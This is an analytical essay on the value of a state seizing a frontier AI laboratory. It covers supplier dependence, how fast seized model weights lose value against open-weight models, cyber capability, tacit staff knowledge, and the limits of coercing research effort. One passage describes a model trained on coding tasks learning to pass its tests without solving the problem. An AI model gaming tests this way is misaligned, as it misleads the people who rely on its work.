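People have argued for longer about this kind of dependence in chip factories. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, and its best factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In May 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist of a state-backed research centre in Beijing, said China must seize TSMC if the United States imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia. Two months later Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would leave its factories "not operable".

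Liu's reason was that a factory depends on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, and the software and diagnosis that keep the machines running. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on the most advanced chips, and its engineers help maintain them. The mirrors inside come from Zeiss in Germany, and Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coating put on silicon wafers before printing. A factory that loses any one of these cannot replace it with more of the others. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could also disable the machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan.

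Liu had an obvious motive to say this, because he wanted to discourage an invasion. A factory would not necessarily stop on the first day, since it keeps some stocks of chemicals and parts. Older production lines do not need extreme ultraviolet machines, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has made fairly advanced chips without them. SMIC's engineers could probably run some of TSMC's older lines until the parts ran out.

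A more troubling objection to Liu's argument is that the suppliers would be refusing for political reasons, which could change. Carmakers, phone companies and armies worldwide need TSMC's chips. If Taiwan surrendered quickly with the factories intact, some governments might prefer to let the parts through. Liu's argument is strongest if the invasion leads to a long war or lasting sanctions, and nobody can know beforehand whether it would.

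China might also be content with idle TSMC factories. American laboratories depend on TSMC far more than Chinese ones do, so a shutdown would hurt them more. This would narrow the gap between the two countries, but it would not speed up China's own progress.

Liu is probably right about the newest chips over years, but less clearly right about older ones over months. The claim is untested because no state has ever seized an advanced chip factory.

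A laboratory that trains new models has much the same weakness as a chip factory: it needs many outside firms to cooperate at once. Those firms can cut off a laboratory from a distance even more easily, because it may not have the machines in its possession. Running an existing model takes far less cooperation, so this weakness is a much stronger argument against a progress gain than against an access gain. But a laboratory that could only run last year's model would not be valuable to own, unlike a factory that could only make last year's chips.

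### How a checkpoint loses value

A seized checkpoint does not become less capable, but it loses value as others get better models. jhallard calls it a "depreciating asset" that falls behind the leading closed models within a quarter and, within a year, risks falling behind what a capable hobbyist can run at home. This is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which found that, in August 2025, models small enough for consumer graphics cards were matching the performance of frontier models within a year.

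The loss of value matters more for some uses than for others. A model that translates intercepted messages still translates them just as well after a rival releases a more capable model. In cyber operations or strategic planning, the other side may be using the more capable model, and a small disadvantage can have serious consequences.

How fast a seized model loses value also depends on what the state could use instead. If the state can buy from the leading laboratories, the seized model should be compared with the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little over one point a month. A seized model that nobody trains further falls behind at that rate once another laboratory passes it.

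A state that cannot buy a capable model can usually still download one, because several companies, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of their best models. Any state with the chips to run these open-weight models can have at least their level of capability. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four months on average, compared with three months in its earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025.

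The four-month estimate comes from a lenient test. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the statistical resamplings. When Epoch required it to have the higher central score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap of 8 points suggests a similar lag, since the frontier rises 14 points a year and takes almost seven months to gain 8.

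CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found a gap of about six months using its own tests. It judged GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Six months is therefore probably a better estimate than four of how long a free model takes to really match a seized one. Even six months may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because closed laboratories do not release everything they have.

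*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and counted the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. If a state had seized Anthropic on 1 September 2026, the day the company released Claude Fable 5.1, and had trained nothing since, no open-weight model would have matched the state's model for 64 days. On 4 November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored about the same. In reality, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was at 368 points by 3 December and Kimi was at 337, so the state would have been well behind the frontier, with a model no better than one that anyone could download.

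If the state had seized the laboratory in June instead, it would have held Fable 5. That model scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro on this index, so its exclusive value would have ended by 4 November, 148 days after its release.

The 64 days are at the short end of the range. In Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. A government that refused to run Chinese weights would have had to wait for Ergo, which came out on 1 December, to replace Fable 5, so its seized checkpoint would have stayed useful for longer than one held by a government willing to run them.

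The lag may soon grow. The United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Anthropic has improved its defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could reach nine months if these measures work. It also gives scores on another Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro does much worse relative to Fable 5.2, scoring 47 against 65. Some of that gap may come from new tests, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed how it calculates the index.

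A state that seizes a checkpoint can also slow its loss of value. With a few good engineers, it could fine-tune the checkpoint for its own tasks or give it better tools, which costs far less than training a successor. That would keep the checkpoint ahead of free models for somewhat longer, perhaps much longer on a narrow task, but once a free model caught up, the engineers could do the same work on that model.

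### Cyber capability and unreleased models

An average over many tasks can hide a large lead in one of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also called Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into an attack.

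Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. A state that seized the company that April would have got a model that outsiders could neither download nor freely buy. The state could also have seized models still in training, months before their release, so the count of days in the Fable example would have started earlier and run longer.

AISI put the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulation weaker evidence because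 it has fewer simulations than short tasks, and it warned that the estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April.

Tests in July 2026 did not support Uren's (2026) claim, made in late June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved it 20 times on average.

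Evidence from the next few months makes Uren's claim look more plausible, though still too strong. In August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. The same month Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the top of the range in AISI's older estimate.

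Seizing a cyber model would also let a state run it without the safeguards and laboratory monitoring that come with bought access. The safeguards block many attacks, and the British and American testers had to have them switched off to measure what the models could do.

Half a year of exclusive use could be very valuable to an intelligence service, because access to a foreign network may last long after the model that found the way in is out of date. But defenders use the same months to repair their software. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with the makers of critical software so that they could find and fix their flaws first, and each fix removes a flaw that a seized copy could be used to exploit.

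## Knowledge that only the staff hold

A state might obtain a laboratory's weights, code, data and machines without learning what the staff know about using them. Some of that knowledge is in documents, which a home government can demand. The rest is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the idea in mid-20th-century Britain and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi had a political purpose: he feared government planning of science, and he thought this knowledge too personal for any state to possess.

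### A laser that nobody could build from papers

In January 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser, later known as the TEA laser, that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He reported in *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with unpublished internal reports. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning a group with a working laser, or by taking on one of its members.

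The laser's inventors left details out of their early articles, partly because they wanted credit for the invention more than they wanted to help rivals copy it, and partly because they did not know those details mattered. *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, in Physics Today, gives an example of a detail they did not know mattered. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire slows a sudden pulse of current. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, but people working from a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers did not work.

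Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found this impossible. Another group succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape by hand, and an American group succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that sharing this knowledge would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

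A state in charge of a laboratory could order its staff to teach their replacements, but teaching takes time from research. One of the laser's inventors said that requests to lecture and attend conferences had halted his development programme for a year. Some scientists guarded their advantage by answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing. A government official who did not know that the length of a wire mattered would not think to ask about it.

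Collins studied only one device, the laser, in a small number of laboratories, and he accepted that a group could reinvent it without help. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced version. The builders who failed in his study also lacked the original apparatus, which a state might have if it seized an entire laboratory.

### Nuclear weapons and the cost of starting again

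In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked whether the same was true of a much larger enterprise. They interviewed American weapons designers and compared the histories of several national programmes. The study is reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

Nuclear weapon designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but one designer said these explained 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. They considered a forecast "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25 per cent of it. For the rest they relied on experience. One designer tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook but failed. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the United States had about fifty good designers by one interviewee's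 count, and about seventy by another's.

The early history of the Livermore laboratory in California resembles a takeover in which the state gets the documents but not the staff. Livermore opened in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, where American scientists had designed the first atomic bombs. Its cleared staff could study Los Alamos's data and diagrams, but relations between the two laboratories were poor and few of the newcomers had designed a weapon. Livermore's first two bombs failed in 1953, one so badly that it left its tower standing, and the laboratory had no successful test until March 1955. Inexperience was only part of the reason, since Livermore had also chosen an untried material, uranium hydride, in the hope of making smaller bombs.

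Soviet scientists had a detailed description of an American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow. They took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. British scientists had more help, because over twenty of them had worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory when they got home, but they still took five years. Early plans for British atomic research had allowed for fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

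Neither case shows how much tacit knowledge matters on its own, because both countries also had to produce their own plutonium. Both succeeded, as did France and China, which also built bombs without much personal contact with an experienced design team. MacKenzie notes that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it. He adds that people can build such skill into equipment over time. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine instead.

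A state can spend four years relearning how to build a bomb and still end up with a useful weapon, but a language model that arrives four years late is nearly worthless. At the pace of progress Epoch AI measured, even a one-year delay would leave a seized laboratory far behind. The time spent relearning what the staff knew could therefore cancel the progress the state hoped to gain from the takeover.

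### What Germany lost in people and in buildings

The laser and bomb cases show that people know things their documents leave out, but not how much those people are worth compared with the equipment. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared the effects of losing each. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and later from Austrian ones, so that some departments lost many scientists and others lost none. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed some departments' facilities and missed others. Neither kind of loss depended on how productive a department was about to become, so Waldinger could attribute later differences in output to the losses.

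In the short run, losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), while losing 10 per cent of its physical capital reduced it by 0.05. Only the damage from the dismissals, not the bombs, persisted in the long run. Departments that lost star scientists suffered much more, because stars attract other successful scientists.

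That last finding complicates the comparison with a takeover. A department that lost its best physicist lost both his knowledge and the people who would have come to work with him, and Waldinger's figures combine the two losses. A laboratory under state control could have the same recruiting problem even if everyone who left had written down all they knew. Also, 10 per cent of a staff may not cost the same as 10 per cent of a building. And much of the science of the 1930s needed little equipment, whereas training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips.

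There is also evidence that some equipment is hard to replace. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition, 2021) summarises a study by Stefano Baruffaldi and Fabian Gaessler of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost equipment and material they had created over years for a particular purpose suffered a large and lasting fall in output, while those who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly.

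The chips an AI laboratory rents are mostly generic, but its training code, data and internal tests are specialised. A state that captured these in working order would gain something a rival could not quickly buy. Waldinger's ratio of four to one may therefore overstate how much more the staff matter than everything else in a laboratory.

### Judgement in a training run

There is less evidence about tacit knowledge in AI laboratories, and most of it comes from people who have worked in them. The work leaves plenty of room for judgement, for example in choosing which experiments to scale up.

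A full training run is too expensive to repeat often, so researchers test ideas on a series of small models, each trained with several times more compute than the last, and extend the trend to full size. Suppose that with the usual method, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable error to 80 per cent of what it was, and that a new method cuts it to 78 per cent. After one step the new method is only 2.5 per cent better, which might be noise. After three steps, or a thousand times the compute, it is about 7 per cent better, if the trend holds. It often does not, and someone has to decide whether to include the new method before anyone can be sure.

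jhallard describes such decisions from the inside. His is the testimony of one former employee, who does not name the laboratory where he worked. In his account, researchers pick some settings on a hunch, trust that a trend will continue, and make critical choices under extreme time pressure. Sometimes an experiment works miraculously and nobody knows why. Sometimes an ordinary-looking run disappoints, and the staff have to dissect it to find out what went wrong.

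Diagnosis also depends on experience. If a model's error suddenly jumps during training, the cause may be a faulty chip, which engineers can replace, or a bad batch of text, which they can skip after going back to an earlier checkpoint. It may also be rounding errors, which they can fix with more precise arithmetic, or a setting that makes each adjustment to the weights too large, which they can lower. An engineer who has seen the same pattern before will try the most likely remedy first, while a newcomer may spend days on the others with thousands of chips idle.

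Judging data takes a similar kind of experience. A model trained on programming tasks and rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Staff discover this by reading many of its answers, and over time they learn which kinds of task are likely to go wrong. They could list the tricks they have seen, but the next model may learn one that is not on the list.

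jhallard gives luck a large part in all this, which somewhat weakens his claim that particular researchers are irreplaceable. If a good result owed more to luck than to judgement, keeping the people responsible would not guarantee another. But he also points out that choices accumulate. OpenAI's early investment in models that reason at length before answering still showed, he wrote in 2026, in its results on mathematics and science. A laboratory's choice of model design affects which machines it buys, which skills its staff develop and what it can attempt a year later. Someone who took over the code would see what the staff had chosen but might not know why.

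### How quickly rivals catch up

Rivals catch up with a laboratory in months. They would take years if its staff held secrets that nobody else could work out. jhallard himself says that leading positions change hands within weeks. Open-weight models also lag only briefly behind closed ones, which is another measure of how fast knowledge spreads.

OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its training in detail. DeepSeek matched it with R1 about four months later, and published both the weights and a description of the method. DeepSeek did not need to seize OpenAI or hire away its research team, but it knew from o1 that the approach worked, so it had fewer alternatives to explore. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so some of the knowledge may have leaked through the product.

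Staff carry knowledge between companies too. Anthropic's founders were senior OpenAI employees who left together over disagreements about safety. The company they started in 2021 became one of OpenAI's closest rivals. OpenAI continued without them and released ChatGPT in 2022. A departing group can apparently take a great deal of capability with it, and a laboratory can survive the loss if enough experienced people remain.

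However, the rivals that catch up have skilled researchers. DeepSeek's staff had already trained large models before R1, so they could fill the gaps in what others had published. A seized laboratory whose researchers had all left would have the same papers but nobody who could fill those gaps. Rapid copying is good evidence that no single laboratory has a monopoly on the important knowledge, but it does not show that a laboratory can manage without people who have that knowledge.

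Where people with this knowledge live therefore matters a good deal. The US government could try to replace Anthropic's researchers with people from OpenAI or Google, if any were willing to come. China also has experienced researchers, who could probably make good use of an American laboratory's code and records. A state with no frontier laboratory of its own would have to keep the original staff or recruit from abroad.

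### Meta's hiring of 2025

In 2025 Meta tried to buy this kind of knowledge. After a disappointing year for its Llama models, it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, with pay packages of up to tens of millions of dollars, according to jhallard. Meta already had money, data centres and a large research staff. In early 2026, jhallard judged that it still had not regained a place among the top American laboratories.

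He was writing too early to be sure. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Axios described as its first model under Alexandr Wang, whom it had brought in the previous summer to lead the effort. Even with willing recruits and ample computing power, the new group took around nine months to release its first model. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model by December came from Amazon, although Meta's Llama models had once dominated that field. That ranking excludes any model whose weights Meta does not release, so it is weak evidence about how capable the company had become.

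jhallard thinks a successful team depends on a particular combination of researchers, leaders, resources and mission, which a company cannot buy one person at a time. Meta's experience is consistent with that. The recruits came from laboratories with different code and habits, and they had to learn to work together. But Meta's rivals were improving all the while, so the recruits might have rebuilt everything they knew in 2025 and still been behind in 2026. Poor management or a bad choice of model design could also have delayed them. If Meta did catch up, its enormous computing budget might deserve as much credit as the new staff. With only one company to look at, nobody can separate these explanations.

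Meta's experiment was also the reverse of a takeover. Its recruits had to leave behind their old code, records and most of their colleagues, whereas a state that took over a laboratory would get the code and records but might lose the people. Nine months is therefore a rough guide to how long experts need to rebuild elsewhere, but it is little help in estimating how long a laboratory would take to recover after losing its experts.

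### Whom a taker would need to keep

Estimates of how many people a laboratory cannot do without vary widely, and none is a measurement. jhallard says that a "handful" of researchers make the difference between the frontier and the middle of the pack. Elsewhere in the essay, he illustrates an argument by imagining the last 50 people whose judgement nobody can replicate, and a laboratory that depends on 200 people. In his invented account of a government coercing Anthropic, losing three or four senior people in a month forces reorganisations that slow down much of the company.

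The fifty to seventy American weapons designers are better documented, but they worked on a different technology with the support of thousands of other people. Dennis points out that the machinists and assemblers had tacit knowledge too. Some designers also had a reason to emphasise their importance, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi took this possible bias seriously, but found that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban agreed that experience was essential. AI researchers have a similar motive to describe themselves as irreplaceable, because doing so raises their pay and discourages a government from coercing them.

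Even the people in charge can badly misjudge how many experts a project needs. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, mostly because the practical problems were much harder than the physicists had expected. Sometimes one person is enough. When the American physicist Merle Tuve wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, he ensured success by bringing in a single graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it. Tuve's own staff were skilled physicists who lacked only experience with cyclotrons.

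Counting specialities gives a rough estimate of how many experienced people a state would need to run an AI laboratory it had taken over. jhallard lists model architecture, optimisation, reinforcement learning, numerical stability, alignment, and work on images and sound. The state would also need people to prepare the data and people to keep a large cluster running. If each of these eight areas needed between five and fifteen experienced people, the total would be between 40 and 120. The number of areas is debatable and the number per area is a guess, so a total as low as twenty or as high as several hundred would not be absurd.

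There is better evidence about which people the state would need. The most important would be those who had recently brought a large model from the first small experiments to release, many of them engineers unknown to outsiders. Waldinger's results are a reason to keep the famous researchers as well, because others stay or join to work with them. Keeping whole teams together would probably work better than picking out the best individuals, since weapons designers and laser builders learned their judgement from colleagues. Replacements would have to work beside the existing staff through at least one full training run before any of them left. AI systems that do research may reduce the number of people needed, but for a takeover in 2026 it would be safer to plan on keeping a hundred or more.

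## Whether research effort can be forced

A state that took over a laboratory and kept a hundred or more of its experienced staff would still need them to try. Even if officials checked that a researcher was at her desk, they couldn't easily tell whether she was offering her best ideas, because most research ideas fail even when everyone works hard, and an idea she kept to herself would leave no trace.

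### The monitoring problem

An official who cannot tell a failed idea from a withheld one cannot punish accurately. Suppose that nine out of ten ideas fail when honest researchers try them, and that one researcher in five is holding back and never produces a success. Before any results come in, the chance that a given researcher is holding back is 20 per cent. It rises to about 22 per cent after one failure and about 42 per cent after ten in a row, so even then the researcher is more likely to be honest than not. If each idea takes a month to test, ten tests take most of a year. If the official instead punished everyone whose first idea failed, he would punish between three and four honest researchers for each one who was holding back.

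Real officials would have more information. An AI laboratory does nearly all its work on computers that keep records, so someone who stops working altogether is easy to spot. The state could also give two teams the same problem and compare their results, or ask other experts to review the work. But the best judges of a researcher's effort are her close colleagues, who are under the same orders and may sympathise with her.

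Roman slave owners had a similar problem when they could not see how hard a slave was trying. Dari-Mattiacci argues in *Slavery and Freedom* that punishment works badly in this situation because it has to be harsher to deter anyone and falls more often on slaves who did nothing wrong. Both effects are costly for a master who has paid a lot to buy or train the slave. Masters therefore tended to use beatings for simple physical work and rewards for work that needed thought and initiative. Some slaves who ran businesses bought their freedom and became rich. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) also found in *Slavery and information* that slaves whose work was hardest to observe had better chances of being freed, both in Rome and in the Atlantic world.

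### Effort and care

The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea had given a different explanation in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984). He divided work into effort-intensive activities, which mainly need exertion, and care-intensive ones, which mainly need attention and judgement. The threat of pain can make someone carry more ore, but it also makes people anxious and therefore careless, so it tends to lower the quality of care-intensive work. At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, the unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free.

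Carelessness does more damage when a worker handles valuable equipment. Fenoaltea estimated that a slave in the American South worked with about $200 of assets that carelessness could damage, a quarter of an average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, the improvements to the land that one slave tended had cost about five times the slave's price. Fenoaltea thought this was why Roman plantations needed closer supervision than American ones and were less efficient. An AI researcher may control thousands of chips, and one careless setting can waste weeks of computing time.

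Fenoaltea and Dari-Mattiacci explain the same facts, but their explanations imply different advice for a state. If the problem is poor information, a state can make its threats work better by watching researchers more closely. If fear itself spoils the work, closer watching may make the results worse. The comparison is loose, because neither of them studied anything like modern research and the threat of prison is not the same as the threat of whipping.

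Some jobs in a laboratory, like carrying ore, are relatively easy to monitor. Officials can see whether the servers are running, whether staff have completed a list of tests and whether customers are getting answers. Threats might therefore keep an existing model in service for some time, which is enough for an access gain. But a progress gain depends on care-intensive work, such as choosing which experiments to scale up or working out why a training run went wrong.

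### Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model

Coercion can make people work harder. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which coercion always increases effort.

An employer in this model has a project that yields something valuable if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The worker chooses her effort, *a*, which is the probability of success, and effort has a personal cost to her, *c(a)*. The employer can reward success and punish failure. He can also spend money on "guns", *g*, which stand for anything that makes it worse for her to refuse the job, such as guards, friendly courts or the confiscation of identity papers. If she refuses, she gets *ū − g*: the value of her best alternative, minus the harm he can do her as she leaves. She accepts only if

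expected pay − expected punishment − *c(a)* ≥ *ū − g*

Each extra unit of guns, *g*, lets the employer cut the wage he pays after a success by one unit. He pays that wage with probability *a*, so the extra unit saves him *a* on average, and he adds guns until the next unit would cost more than it saves. Coercion is therefore worth more to him when the worker works harder, because success is then more likely.

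A worker's outside options matter for the same reason. If her alternatives are poor, the employer can get effort from her more easily, so he asks for more of it and gains more from coercing her. A worker with good alternatives is coerced less and works less hard.

By this reasoning, a state that wanted to force people to do research should start by cutting off their other job options. AI researchers have unusually good alternatives. jhallard adds that a surprising share of the core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so those who matter most have the most options and the least need for a salary. In *The economics of child soldiering*, Blattman (2010) summarises his work with Bernd Beber on how rebel groups recruit. That work started from a similar observation, that able people know they have good alternatives and run away if coerced. A group that relies on force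 therefore tends to be left with less able recruits.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also let workers choose which skills to learn before the employer decides how much force to use. The employer coerces workers more when they are more valuable to him, so they learn fewer skills that are useful only in their present job and more that would help them leave. They even have a reason to sabotage his equipment. In an AI laboratory, job-specific skills include knowing the quirks of its own code and clusters, which somebody has to keep learning as the machines and models change.

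The model fits research badly in one respect, because research can often fail even when people try. In the model's basic version, the employer loses nothing by punishing a worker, and he punishes only failure. If people's efforts succeed four times in five, he rarely has to punish anyone, but at one time in five he must punish most of the workers who tried or give up the threat.

### A researcher's choice under threat and under reward

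Suppose a researcher can spend the next few months on either of two projects. The routine one, improving an existing tool, has a 95 per cent chance of success and is worth $1 million to the state if it succeeds. The risky one, developing a new training method, has a 20 per cent chance of success and is worth $20 million if it succeeds. On average the routine project yields $0.95 million and the risky one $4 million, so the state should want her to choose the risky one.

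If the state threatens her with a year in prison for failing, her expected time in prison is 0.05 years for the routine project and 0.8 years for the risky one, so she chooses the routine project. A ten-year sentence raises these to 0.5 and 8 years, which gives her even more reason to avoid the risky project.

A cleverer state might imprison everyone who fails to produce a major result. Routine work would then guarantee prison, so a researcher would choose a risky project that gives her a 20 per cent chance of avoiding it. But if 100 researchers did this and worked honestly, only 20 would remain free after the first round and four after the second.

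Suppose the state instead offers $5 million for a major result and $200,000 for a routine one, with no penalty for failure. The risky project is then worth an expected $1 million to her and the routine one $190,000, so she chooses the risky one. After paying her, the state keeps an average of $3 million, compared with $0.76 million from the routine project.

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), Manso analysed this kind of choice over more than one period and found that the best incentive schemes tolerate or even reward early failure, reward long-term success and offer job security. Under such a scheme, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails (Manso, *Incentives for Innovation*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008). Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory experiment on business strategy. People whose pay tolerated early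 failure and rewarded later success explored more and were more likely to find a new approach. The experiment compared ways of paying willing participants, so it is only indirect evidence about threats.

If the state offers rewards but doesn't penalize failure, a researcher who objects to the whole project can draw her salary and fail on purpose. A bonus changes which project a willing researcher picks, but it may do little to persuade someone who doesn't want to do the work at all.

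### Leaving, refusing, slowing down and complying

A researcher who dislikes the new management could leave, refuse openly, stay but work slowly, or comply. A state has very different powers over each of these responses.

The US government cannot ordinarily stop people from resigning, but it can make leaving less attractive. Denying someone a passport would achieve little, because rival laboratories are nearby. A secrecy law would do more. If the government classified a laboratory's methods, a researcher who left could not lawfully use them at a competitor, which would then have less reason to hire her. The government can also use visas to put pressure on foreign staff. A worker on an H-1B visa who loses her job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, so a threat to her status is serious. But carrying out the threat would send her abroad, possibly to a rival country. jhallard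 suggests subtler measures, such as faster visa renewals for staff at laboratories that cooperate.

China's government has more control over its own researchers than a foreign occupier would, because it can stop them from leaving the country. In 2025 it reportedly restricted foreign travel by some of DeepSeek's staff. A foreign occupier could close the borders of the territory it held, but it could not reach staff who were travelling or working in offices elsewhere, and anyone with enough warning would leave before it arrived.

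American law forbids the US government to threaten researchers' families. An authoritarian government could threaten relatives living in its own country, even if the laboratory were abroad. A researcher in California whose parents live in that country might therefore be easier to coerce than a colleague whose whole family is American.

A state can punish open refusal because it can see it. A home government could have the objectors dismissed, and an occupier could imprison them. This may frighten others into obeying, but the state loses the work of everyone it removes. If nearly the whole staff refuses at once, the threat of dismissal isn't credible, because carrying it out would leave the laboratory with almost no staff.

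Working slowly is the hardest response to prevent, because research is hard to monitor. In jhallard's fictional account of a government coercing Anthropic, an "invisible slowdown" begins before anyone resigns. People work fewer late nights, write more formally and document their decisions to protect themselves. The laboratory still delivers the model the government ordered, but takes twice as long. He has no measurements to support this, but it is plausible for work that depends on people voluntarily doing more than their contracts require.

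A slowdown of that size would defeat the purpose of a takeover. If a seized laboratory started level with the frontier and then progressed at half its rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, it would be 7 points behind after a year, almost as far behind as open-weight models are.

Researchers who comply with the state can still differ widely in how much they contribute. A researcher can carry out an order exactly and never mention that it is a bad idea. Travel bans and secrecy laws keep researchers at the laboratory, but those researchers may do only what they are told. To get more from them, a state would need to offer pay, interesting work or a cause they believe in.

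### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

In the best-known case of AI staff resisting new management, a revolt restored Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. On Monday 20 November, three days after the board dismissed him, employees circulated a letter threatening to leave unless all the directors resigned and he came back. About 500 had signed when City AM published *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 out of 770 had signed, or 97 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

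Microsoft had offered all the signatories jobs in a new research unit under Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, according to the letter. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay of anyone who left. The board relented, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers replaced three of the directors who had removed Altman, Fortune (2023) reported. One of the three, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had signed the letter.

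This shows how quickly a laboratory's staff can organise, and how weak a board is when they do. It is much weaker evidence that staff would resist on principle. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would almost certainly not go ahead without Altman, according to another report in Fortune (2023). The same report said that a venture capital firm was understood to have helped draft the letter. Almost nobody had to carry out the threat to leave, so it is unknown how many would have gone.

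Unlike the board, the US government could also have pressed Microsoft and Salesforce, both American companies, to withdraw their offers. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, this would have lowered *ū* for the whole staff at once. A foreign state that seized the lab could not have done this, and American companies would probably have competed to hire anyone who escaped.

### Project Maven and the disputes of 2026

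Staff have also protested against military work, which is closer to what a takeover might involve. In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

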